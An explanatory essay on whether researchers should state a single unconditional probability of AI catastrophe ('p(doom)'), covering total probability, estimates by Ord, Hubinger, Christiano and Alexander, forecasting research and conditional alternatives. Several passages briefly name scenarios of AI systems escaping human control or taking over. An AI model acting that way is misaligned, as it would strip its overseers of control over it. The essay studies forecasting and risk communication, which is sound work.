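# The case for keeping unconditional AI catastrophe probabilities despite their flaws

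## What a single catastrophe probability says, and what is said against it

Many people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence give a single number for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. They informally call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term seems to date from 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. For years, it was used mostly by members of that forum and AI researchers. It spread further in 2023, after the release of the language model GPT-4, and reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, published a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend),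 backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many readers learned for the first time that researchers routinely share such estimates.

Critics replied within days. Some want people to stop giving numbers at all, and others would replace the single number with scenarios or conditional estimates. Defenders accept much of this criticism but hold that the single number is still useful in ways the replacements are not.

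### Credences, conditions and scenarios

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone can have a credence of 0.1 that it will rain tomorrow without having a theory of the weather or a record of similar days. Every probability given for AI catastrophe is a credence, because nobody has a set of past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

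A conditional probability is the chance of an event on the supposition that something else is true, for instance the chance of catastrophe if governments agree to pause AI development. With D for the catastrophe and s for the supposition, the definition is

P(D|s) = P(D and s) / P(s)

The conditional probability P(D | s) is the share of the probability a person gives to s in which D also happens. The unconditional probability P(D) is the chance of D averaged over every way the future might go, including how people respond to the risk. A scenario is a described course of events, and its probability, if it has one, is called the scenario weight.

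Now take a list of scenarios of which exactly one will happen. If D happens, it happens together with exactly one of them, so P(D) is the sum of all the terms P(D and s). By the definition above, each of those terms equals P(D|s) × P(s). That gives the law of total probability:

P(D) = sum over scenarios s of P(D|s) × P(s)

Anyone who holds a full set of conditional estimates and a weight for each scenario has an implied unconditional probability, even if they never state it. Those estimates and weights cannot be recovered from the unconditional probability alone, because many different combinations give the same total.

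### Ord's one in ten

The best-known figure of this kind comes from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years. His explanation in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview from the time of the book, illustrates the law of total probability. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he thought humanity had an 80% chance of coming through still in charge of its future, and so a 20% chance of losing it. The total is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the scenarios with such an AI, plus roughly nothing for the scenarios without one.

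Other pairs of probabilities also multiply to 10%. One person might be certain that superhuman AI will arrive and give it a one in ten chance of going wrong. Another might give it only a one in five chance of arriving this century, but a one in two chance of going wrong if it does. They hold quite different views but report the same risk. The total can also change for reasons that have little to do with safety. If Ord's first factor rose to 90% and the second stayed the same, the risk would become 18%, even though nobody had learned anything new about how hard such systems are to control.

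People often leave out three features of Ord's estimate when they repeat it. One is the outcome, an existential catastrophe, which includes human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he was not claiming AI would kill everyone. An AI that had taken control might find humans interesting enough to keep.

Ord's estimate also allows for humanity's response. In the book he writes that his figures include the possibility that people start to take the risks seriously, and that they would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual. He puts the total risk from all causes at one in six and compares it to Russian roulette, saying that humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun but that he expects it to remove one before pulling the trigger. Read literally, that implies a conditional risk of about one in three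 on the current course and an unconditional risk of one in six.

The last is how rough the number is. Ord described his credence as an average over a broad range of values that a better-informed person might settle on, and he said that someone who preferred 2% would not disagree with him by much or need to act very differently. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he kept the estimate at one in ten. He had rounded most of his figures to the nearest factor of ten, and the news about AI since the book was too mixed to move the estimate that far in either direction.

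### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Recent public statements vary a lot in how precise they are. One of the less precise comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The figure is unconditional, with no deadline and no definition of the outcome. He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", which excludes any middling future, so he probably did not choose his categories with much care.

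Hubinger's statement is far more definite. He gives an unconditional probability that all humans will die within ten years, though "more than 10%" is a lower bound and could mean 11% or 90%. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him at greater length on where he thinks the risk comes from. He thinks present models pose little danger, but worries about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their own successors. One scenario therefore accounts for most of his number, but he doesn't state how likely that scenario is or how likely extinction would be if it happened.

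Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, joined its nonprofit board in the same month. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the "all-things-considered" risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He added that the numbers express his subjective beliefs and his rough sense of the problem's size, and that he has no model that would yield precise or stable estimates. He also made a conditional claim without giving a number, saying that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently.

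*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Christiano gave different figures in a public lecture in November. He put the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that within a year AI misalignment would stop his listeners from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. He also gave a conditional figure, something like a coin flip for an AI takeover if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. It is hard to know how to interpret the difference between 4% in September and 20% in November. Christiano may have become much more worried, but collateral damage is a wider category than irreversible loss of control, so some of the jump, possibly most of it, could come from the wording. In 2023 he had also given different figures for different outcomes, when Fortune (2023) quoted him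 giving up to a 50-50 chance of "doom" soon after human-level AI, and 10 to 20% for an AI takeover in which most humans die.

The most detailed recent statement is the blogger Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He puts his p(doom) at 20% and gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before AI passes the point where humans could no longer stop it. He settled on 20% before he thought a pause was realistic, so he considers lowering it to perhaps 12%. The law of total probability gives 12% if a pause removes all of the risk (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 0% = 12%). He keeps 20% because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger, and delay alone doesn't lower p(doom). He also expects pauses to happen more often in worlds that were safer to begin with.

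His actual view is that the risk is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% with a pause still possible. If "a few" means two, then 18% = 0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × x, where x is the risk given a pause, so x is 12%. The ten-point gap between 22% and 12% would not measure how much good a pause does, because part of it reflects the kind of world in which governments agree to one. A conditional probability describes what to expect on learning that something is true, which can differ from the effect of making it true.

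### The charges

These examples already contain most of what critics hold against the practice. There are five main charges.

- The outcome is undefined. Axios calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI to make biological weapons to systems that escape human control. Even Ord's figure leaves doubt: *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, asks whether his one in ten includes the deliberate misuse of powerful AI. The choice can matter more than any disagreement about facts. Alexander's 20% is for AI that wants to eliminate the human population. If that does not happen, he sees a further 30% chance that the future goes permanently wrong in some other way, so on a definition like Ord's his figure would be about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%.

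- The number averages over choices that people have yet to make. A government deciding how fast to let companies build AI needs to know the risk on each path open to it. An unconditional figure already has the speaker's guess about that decision mixed into it.

- Nobody can score it in time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock taught forecasters to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is not much of a method when the forecast is the death of everyone.

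- It looks more precise than it is. For Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, to state a probability is to imply expertise, and no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes much the same complaint about Hubinger's 10%, which sounds scientific and lends authority to what she considers a wild claim. (She also restates his "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shows how easily a deadline gets lost in retelling.) Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20%, agrees with the critics here. Anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", he said in remarks that appear in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

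- It may influence what it predicts. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) recounts. An alarming forecast that people believed could then make itself false. Ord is wary of leaning on this. Everyone could see that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and states built them partly for that reason. He also expects opinions about AI to differ, so that the developers who go ahead will be the ones who happen to think the risk is small.

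Some of these objections weaken the number more than others. A speaker can answer the first in one sentence by naming an outcome and a date, as Hubinger did. The objection about false precision is partly about etiquette. In his post, Alexander rounds to 20% in part because figures like 18% annoy readers, and he admits he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. The objection about averaging is more serious because averaging is what makes the probability unconditional, so careful wording can't remove it. Defining the terms well doesn't solve the problems of scoring and influence either, though conditional estimates of extinction are no easier to score, and a vivid scenario can frighten people into action as well as a percentage can.

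### What defenders want the number for

Harford observes that people make forecasts for small talk, to get attention and to build a reputation, and only sometimes to inform decisions. Defenders of p(doom) have four better uses in mind.

Defenders of a single catastrophe probability say that events can count for or against a number with an outcome and a date, which is not true of "AI could be very dangerous". Two people with different probabilities can also look for odds at which both would want to bet. People can use the numbers to compare causes as well. Ord put climate change and nuclear war at one in a thousand each, pandemics at one in thirty and AI at one in ten, and together those figures amount to an argument about where effort should go. Speakers also commit themselves when they give a number. Someone who has said 2% in public cannot easily claim later to have been as worried as someone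 who said 50%, and anyone who hears both numbers knows that the two disagree, which might not be clear from two essays full of "serious concerns". Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments depend on being able to compare views in this way when they collect such numbers from many people.

It matters whether each of these uses would still be possible if people published conditional estimates or scenarios instead of the unconditional probability. But if someone publishes a complete set of conditional estimates and the probability of each scenario, any reader can calculate the unconditional probability using the law of total probability. To really drop the unconditional probability, people would have to withhold the scenario probabilities or never form them.

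## The case for stating one number

### Words without odds

Defenders of numbers usually begin by pointing out that people interpret verbal descriptions of risk differently. In March 1951, American intelligence officials concluded that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". The chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman because he and his staff had thought the phrase meant something much less likely. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls that he then asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant. Although they had all agreed to the wording, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

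Ten years later a similar misreading may have contributed to the Bay of Pigs disaster. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

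Kent's remedy was a fixed vocabulary. He and a colleague first collected 11 phrases and attached odds to each, then realised that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels of probability.

| Kent's phrase | Chance of the event |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87 to 99% |
| Probable | 63 to 87% |
| Chances about even | 40 to 60% |
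| Probably not | 20 to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2 to 12% |

Ord's one in ten falls in the bottom row, so in Kent's vocabulary, Ord believes that AI will almost certainly not cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Few readers would guess from that sentence that he considers AI a bigger risk than pandemics, nuclear war and climate change put together. Kent himself noted that if an analyst calls a 30% chance of something important "improbable", readers will probably take a more negative view of it than the analyst intended.

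Kent's vocabulary never became official in his time, and the CIA later conceded, in its introduction to his essay, that his efforts to quantify did not prevail. Some colleagues pinned the chart to their walls, and others laughed at it. Kent called his most determined opponents "poets" because they thought a writer on such matters could convey only a general feel. He admitted they had a point, because many readers are poets too and miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer picks the word. More recently, *AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, 2024) urged AI safety researchers to adopt the same remedy, standard terms for ranges of probability. But a glossary only helps readers who follow it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as above 90%, and readers tend to take it as 65 to 75%.

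Kent did not want odds on everything, though. For some important events, the evidence shows only that they are neither certain nor impossible. He wanted analysts to call these "possible", without any adjective, in the hope that readers would make contingency plans. One of his examples of something nobody can know is a decision that a foreign government has not yet made, and the future of AI depends on many decisions like that. So a critic of p(doom) could fairly cite Kent and say only that an AI catastrophe is possible. But "possible" covers even very unlikely events. Kent pointed out that any of ten horses in a race could possibly win, even one with three legs. A government with many possible disasters to prepare for needs some way to tell which are more likely.

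Tetlock objects that vague forecasts let forecasters avoid accountability. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a series of talks on forecasting, Tetlock (2015) said that high-status pundits have learned to appear to take risks without taking them. They describe a vivid future, very good or very bad, but leave out the conditions, the date and the likelihood. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* quotes one of his examples, a confident forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow. If they don't, the forecaster wasn't wrong, because "may" also means "may not". In an interview for Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games*, he said that a forecaster who called a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 a "distinct possibility" would have been safe whatever happened, since people read the phrase as anything from about 20% to 80%. Some expressions are more precise. In his slides *How much better can we get*, "a real possibility"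 covers 22 to 89%, while "slam dunk" covers only 95 to 100%.

Vague forecasts can still be checked. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* does this by asking readers what probability they infer from a text and scoring their answers. But an author who scores badly can say that the readers misunderstood. A single numerical forecast is also hard to refute. If someone gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2035 and none happens, that doesn't prove them wrong. A large set of numerical forecasts is easier to check, because events given a 20% chance should happen about a fifth of the time, but forecasts of distant catastrophes rarely come in large sets with known outcomes.

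### Alexander's defence

Many people would give a probability of rain tomorrow but object to giving one for AI catastrophe, because nobody can count past cases or build a model that others trust. Scott Alexander answers this objection in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024).

One argument for stating a number is that it is more precise than words. Suppose a team of experts studies whether people can reach Mars by 2050 and concludes, without any formal model, that it is very unlikely. Nobody would object to that sentence, but it is also very unlikely that people will reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, and those trips are much less likely than one to Mars. The team could invent more phrases and teach everyone what they mean, or it could say 5%. "Likely" and "unlikely" give a speaker two options, qualifying each with "very" or "somewhat" gives four, and whole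 percentages give about a hundred. "Unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, though a space agency might well act differently at each.

Alexander then argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. He gives three cases where the probability of heads is 50%: a fair coin, a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way, and an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without saying how. The person giving the probability knows far more about the fair coin than about the unknown process. Ordinary words work the same way. A philosopher who has spent a lifetime on whether God exists and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds can both say they aren't sure, and anyone who wants to know how much thought went into the answer can ask.

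Third, Alexander appeals to results. Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, might tell a client that a president has a 17% chance of impeachment. The team has no frequency to work from, but things it rates at 17% happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar numbers, and an oil trader who used its figures would do better over the long run than one who guessed. Alexander thinks a number that behaves like a probability in all these ways should be called one, and that the remaining objections are metaphysical. If critics still object to the word, he'll call it a "shmrobability". He then gives his shmrobabilities of a Mars landing before 2050 (66%) and of AI destroying all humans before 2100 (20%), and asks readers to treat them exactly like probability estimates. This goes further than his evidence. Samotsvety's impeachment number is credible because the team has a long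 record on questions that have since resolved, and nobody has a record like that for human extinction.

Alexander next answers a fourth objection, that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He replies that a probability is what reasoning produces. He compares reporting that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe to reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases people learn what an informed person concluded, and they can read the arguments if they want them. Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher, had objected to this use of numbers in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of a written debate. He was criticizing Ord's 50% chance of superhuman AI this century, which Ord based on the overall view of experts. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too and puts the chance at 0.00001%,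 after which a third expert calls them both fools. He says nobody has learned anything, because the numbers have replaced arguments. He's right that such an exchange can't settle who is correct, but it does show how far apart the three are, and Alexander doesn't claim much more than that for a bare number.

Finally, Alexander considers whether AI is too hard to model. He agrees that people should hold these probabilities more lightly than ones about politics or rockets, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that someone who knew nothing should say 50%, and that this sounds absurd because everyone does know something, for example that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

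The 50% figure is the weakest step in Alexander's argument. It depends on dividing the future into "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't", and an equally ignorant person who divided it into destruction, great benefit and no great change would give destruction a probability of one third. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), from the podcast Increments, attacks this claim among others, though it doesn't defend the view that probabilities must be frequencies. The rest of Alexander's case doesn't need the 50% figure, because he thinks nobody is completely ignorant about AI.

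Nearly all of these arguments favor numbers over words, so they support a conditional number equally well. "About 30% if nobody slows down" is as compact as "about 20%", and neither rests on a frequency. Readers would also find the conditional number clearer than "quite likely if nobody slows down". Preferring the unconditional figure requires a further reason, and the most common one is that people have to act before they know which conditions will hold.

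### Does acting imply a number?

Suppose a traveller can buy $10 insurance that would refund a $500 air fare, a case like one Holden Karnofsky works through in *Bayesian Mindset*. If the chance of using the insurance is 1%, it is worth 1% × $500 = $5 on average, so the traveller shouldn't buy it. The break-even point is $10 / $500 = 2%. A traveller who buys the insurance is therefore acting as if the chance is above 2%, and one who declines is acting as if it is below, even if they have never thought about probabilities. Friedman and colleagues make the same point about foreign policy, arguing that nobody can support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the expected costs.

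Alexander made this argument with a story that Masrani quotes. NASA tells the president that a saucer-shaped craft is heading for Earth, and the president refuses to act because he has no model of the possible outcomes. A real president would alert the military but not banana plantations, because he'd think the aliens more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

The argument works best against people who think that refusing to estimate a risk is neutral. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea how AI will go, it will be fine. Carrying on as before is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the risk is low enough or if no worthwhile measure would reduce it.

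It is a much weaker argument for stating one number, because a choice usually reveals only a bound. The traveller who declines the insurance might think the chance is 1.9% or one in a million. Decisions about AI can be even less revealing. Suppose some ministers believe that a safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, and that lowering the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points would be worth the money. They should fund the programme if they think the risk is at least 1%. A minister who puts the risk at 2% will vote the same way as one who puts it at 50%, so an observer who knows their reasoning learns only that both estimates are at least 1%. An observer who doesn't know their reasoning learns less, because the vote also depends on how well they expect the programme to work and how bad they think the catastrophe would be. Even the traveller's purchase is ambiguous,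 since people who think the chance is 1% sometimes buy insurance for peace of mind.

In theory, many choices at different prices would narrow the bounds to a single number. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, replies that the probabilities which fit someone's behaviour need not be what they believe. He also defends people who, for some pairs of events, decline to judge which is more likely or whether both are equally likely. A set of probabilities can represent such a person's beliefs, and they can follow a rule called maximality, which excludes an option only if some alternative has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set.

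Under this rule, a traveller whose credence spans 1% to 5% values the insurance at $5 to $25. The $10 price falls within that range, so buying and declining are both acceptable, and the traveller can choose on other grounds. DiGiovanni's own example is whether working to pause AI would reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe. Someone who can't tell may still decide what to do by following moral rules that don't depend on the distant consequences, and that decision doesn't reveal a hidden best guess.

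The philosopher Adam Elga disagrees, arguing in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. Two bets illustrate the problem with inexact ones. The first loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single credence will want at least one of the bets, because their expected values always add up to $5. But someone whose credence covers 10 to 80% may refuse the first, since at 80% it loses $5 on average, and then refuse the second, since at 10% it loses $7.50 on average, which means giving up a guaranteed $5. DiGiovanni holds that people with indeterminate beliefs can avoid such traps, and someone who remembers refusing the first bet could decide to take the second. Either way, Elga's conclusion is about ideal reasoners.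 It doesn't follow that a real person has an exact credence about AI, or that they should publish it if they do.

Masrani rejects the whole picture because he thinks people decide by inventing options, criticising them and acting on whichever survives. When a friend asked whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested part-time work or a leave of absence instead of weighing the two choices. The advice is sensible, and the president in the story should also look for better options. But some of the criticisms the president would hear would be about likelihood. An adviser who says that shooting at the craft would probably start a war is giving a probability in words, and the president might reasonably ask how probable a war is.

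### What rounding costs

Alexander also cites studies which found that the last digit of a good forecaster's number carries information. Friedman, Tetlock and their colleagues tested this on data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study that Tetlock co-led and a US intelligence research agency funded. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

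They graded accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin and graded it again. Two bins stand for phrases such as "we believe", which show little more than whether the writer puts the chance above or below 50%. Three bins stand for low, moderate and high confidence. To represent verbal scales, they tried both seven equal bins and the seven unequal bins that US intelligence guidelines recommended at the time. The table gives the average increase in error.

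| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Official seven-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in groups | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original errors were so small. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, their score is 0.0004. With two bins, the 2% becomes 25% and the score becomes 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as large. The median losses were smaller, at 142% for superforecasters with two bins and 22% for everyone.

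A number is far better than "we believe", but for most people it is only slightly better than a good seven-step scale. The average superforecaster could use about 11 bins, while a typical forecaster outside that group could use between three and four, according to the paper's statistical model. The test favors words, however, because it assumes that every reader takes a phrase to mean the middle of its bin. Kent's board members disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant even though they had approved the phrase, so the loss from using words is probably larger than the table suggests.

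Many published estimates of AI catastrophe are below 15%, the range where rounding hurt ordinary forecasters' accuracy least. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts from 0 to 14% to the middle of that range raised the average error by 3.4% but slightly improved the median score. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the average score improved as well. The same rounding made superforecasters much less accurate. This suggests that the difference between 3% and 10% is meaningful when an excellent forecaster states it, but may be noise in most other people's estimates.

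The obvious objection is that these were short-term questions, which people forecast an average of 76 days before they closed. The organisers chose only questions that would have clear answers during the study. The results held at both shorter and longer horizons in the data, but the researchers say they can't tell whether the same is true of forecasts several years out. The participants were also volunteers who got regular feedback, which nobody estimating the risk of extinction this century will get. DiGiovanni adds that using these results to judge forecasts about a world with superhuman AI requires a belief about how well the skill transfers, and there is no direct evidence to base one on. His objection doesn't show that rounding would help. If a forecaster has any ability to tell riskier futures from safer ones, rounding the estimate can't be expected to improve it, though the loss of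 accuracy could be too small to matter.

The study compared numbers with words, so it isn't evidence for or against making the number unconditional. Rounding "30% without a pause" to "unlikely without a pause" would presumably also lose information.

### Replies to the charge of false precision

Every defender accepts that precision has limits. Someone who asks a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and hears "0.50496847" will think the answer is silly. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton takes this as a sign that most people already accept some imprecision. Alexander says much the same about a 45.11782% chance of a Mars landing. The harder problem is that, in ordinary conversation, a person who says 12.4% seems to know more than one who says 10%, even if both are guessing. The easiest fix is to round, as Alexander did with his own 20%. Rounding removes the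 suggestion of exactness, but listeners still can't tell whether "10%" came from a year's work or a moment's thought.

Speakers can give a range instead, such as 5 to 20%, but a range is harder to interpret than a single number, even if it looks more modest. A range for a mountain's height either contains the true height or doesn't. An AI catastrophe will either happen or not, so we will never observe a true probability to compare with the range. The speaker could mean that reasonable people disagree within those limits, that more thought might lead them anywhere between the two, or that they refuse to settle on one value. The endpoints are also about as arbitrary as a single number, as DiGiovanni concedes, although he thinks a range is less arbitrary overall. A reader who needs a number for a calculation will often use the midpoint, which the speaker never endorsed. And a very wide range,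 such as 1 to 60%, protects the speaker just as "distinct possibility" does.

Another option is to keep the number and add a level of confidence, as in "10%, but with low confidence". This takes only a few more words. The drawback is that confidence levels are vague in the way Kent complained about, and people confuse them with probabilities. The two are separate in principle, since most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But Friedman and colleagues found them hard to tell apart in the US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin was trying to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Most readers would conclude that the NSA thought it less likely, but it may only have thought the evidence thinner. Someone who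 hears "10%, low confidence" could similarly conclude that the real risk is below 10%, even though low confidence gives no reason to adjust the estimate in either direction.

Some speakers worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* summarises research on this. When communicators expressed their uncertainty numerically, people became less sure of the number, as they should, but did not lose trust in its source. The research was about facts and statistics, so it may not apply to guesses about extinction.

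The most informative reply is to report resilience, meaning how far the number would move in response to new evidence or more thought. Suppose each of Alexander's coins lands heads ten times in a row. Someone who is certain that the first coin is fair still gives 50% to heads on its next toss, so that estimate is resilient. The other coin's bias is unknown, and if they began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, their probability of heads on its next toss rises from 50% to (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%.

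A forecaster can say something similar about AI, such as "10%, but if I spent another week on this I'd expect to move by about five points". This is longer and will sound strange to most audiences. The size of the expected change also depends on what evidence the speaker has in mind, because a week of reading might change the estimate little and a year of watching new AI systems might change it a lot. This format also doesn't capture every kind of doubt. DiGiovanni points out that people who suspend judgement may expect to remain undecided however long they think, so their difficulty isn't that a number would be unstable.

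What a person says about the resilience of their credence also has to be consistent with the number they give. By the law of total probability, their present credence equals the average of the credences they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone at 10% thinks a year of safety research will leave them at either 2% or 34%. They must give the good result a 75% chance and the bad one a 25% chance, since 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 34% = 10%. If they thought the bad result was more than 25% likely, they should already be above 10%. Stating both conditional estimates and their weights takes longer than saying "10%", but it also shows the listener which findings would change the person's mind.

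## The case for conditional estimates and scenarios instead

### Forecasting a choice and making one

Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient with a serious infection has a 2% chance of dying if he finishes his antibiotics and a 30% chance if he doesn't. Patients like him finish the course about half the time, so the doctor puts his overall chance of dying at 16%. A life insurer could use that figure, but the patient can't, because it includes a guess about what he will decide. An overall figure could even mislead him. If he seemed so conscientious that the doctor felt sure he'd finish, the doctor would put his overall risk at 2%. But if he took that to mean he was in no danger and threw the pills away, his risk would be 30%.

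Many critics of p(doom) think the risk of AI catastrophe depends on what people choose to do. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes the risk seriously but calls "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept. He argues that people can make choices that lead almost inevitably to catastrophe within decades, or choices that make it extremely unlikely. The phrase began to frustrate him when he kept hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own decisions didn't affect the outcome.

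The best-known conditional claim about AI is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. Soares attaches further conditions in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), where he says that building it soon would be a death sentence if developers used anything like present methods and understanding. When Raskin, in *Interview with Nate Soares*, asked about flaws in the argument, Soares pointed out that the title isn't *We All Die*. He sees plenty of hope, but only in not building it, since world leaders could decide that they don't want to die of this and shut the work down. The "everyone dies" half of the title also allows for exceptions. On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares it to shouting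 "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, in the hope that the friend will put the vial down.

Yet Soares also has an unconditional view. He told Raskin that he expects to die from AI and called this his top guess, so he presumably doubts that leaders will act in time. He also uses other people's unconditional numbers. He told Greenberg that if the head of an AI company sees a double-digit chance of killing everyone, that person should admit to gambling with everyone's lives and say that nobody should be allowed to. This complaint would be harder to make against executives who had published only conditional estimates and did not say which conditions they expected.

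The strength of the argument from choice depends on who is choosing. Most people have almost no influence over whether governments slow AI down, so for them that decision is something to forecast. Even a powerful government controls only its own policy. Suppose American officials put the risk at 20% if the United States races ahead. They think slowing down would cut the risk to 2% if China slowed down too, but raise it to 25% if China carried on alone. If they give China a 60% chance of following, the risk after slowing is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 25% = 11.2%, and slowing looks wise. If they give it only a 10% chance, the risk is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 25% = 22.7%, which is slightly worse than racing.

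The officials are right to keep their own decision out of the forecast, but they have to forecast China's, because an estimate conditional on one party's choice still averages over everyone else's choices.

### Better numbers or no numbers

Yudkowsky attacked p(doom) in a thread on X, which *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces in full. He says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for the arrival of human-level AI, only for them to start trading p(doom) instead. The first of his five complaints is that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the chance of catastrophe if people take a particular action. The second is that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how things work. Conditional estimates address the first complaint and partly address the second.

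Yudkowsky's other three complaints also apply to conditional estimates, such as p(doom) given no treaty. He thinks that forcing rough intuitions into numbers may distort them, that most people lack the calibration training to give a meaningful figure, and that the number's real social role is as a badge of identity, "some sort of weird astrological sign".

He would rather ask for the minimum policy that is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Several people who commented on the post couldn't tell whether he meant a policy for one government or a treaty, or whether it would have to reduce the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. The uncertainty about the risk level is a real difficulty, because a policy is sufficient only relative to some level of risk that the speaker will accept. Two people could both answer "an international ban" when one thinks a ban would leave a 1% risk and the other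 thinks 30%, so his question replaces a vague number with a policy and an unstated number.

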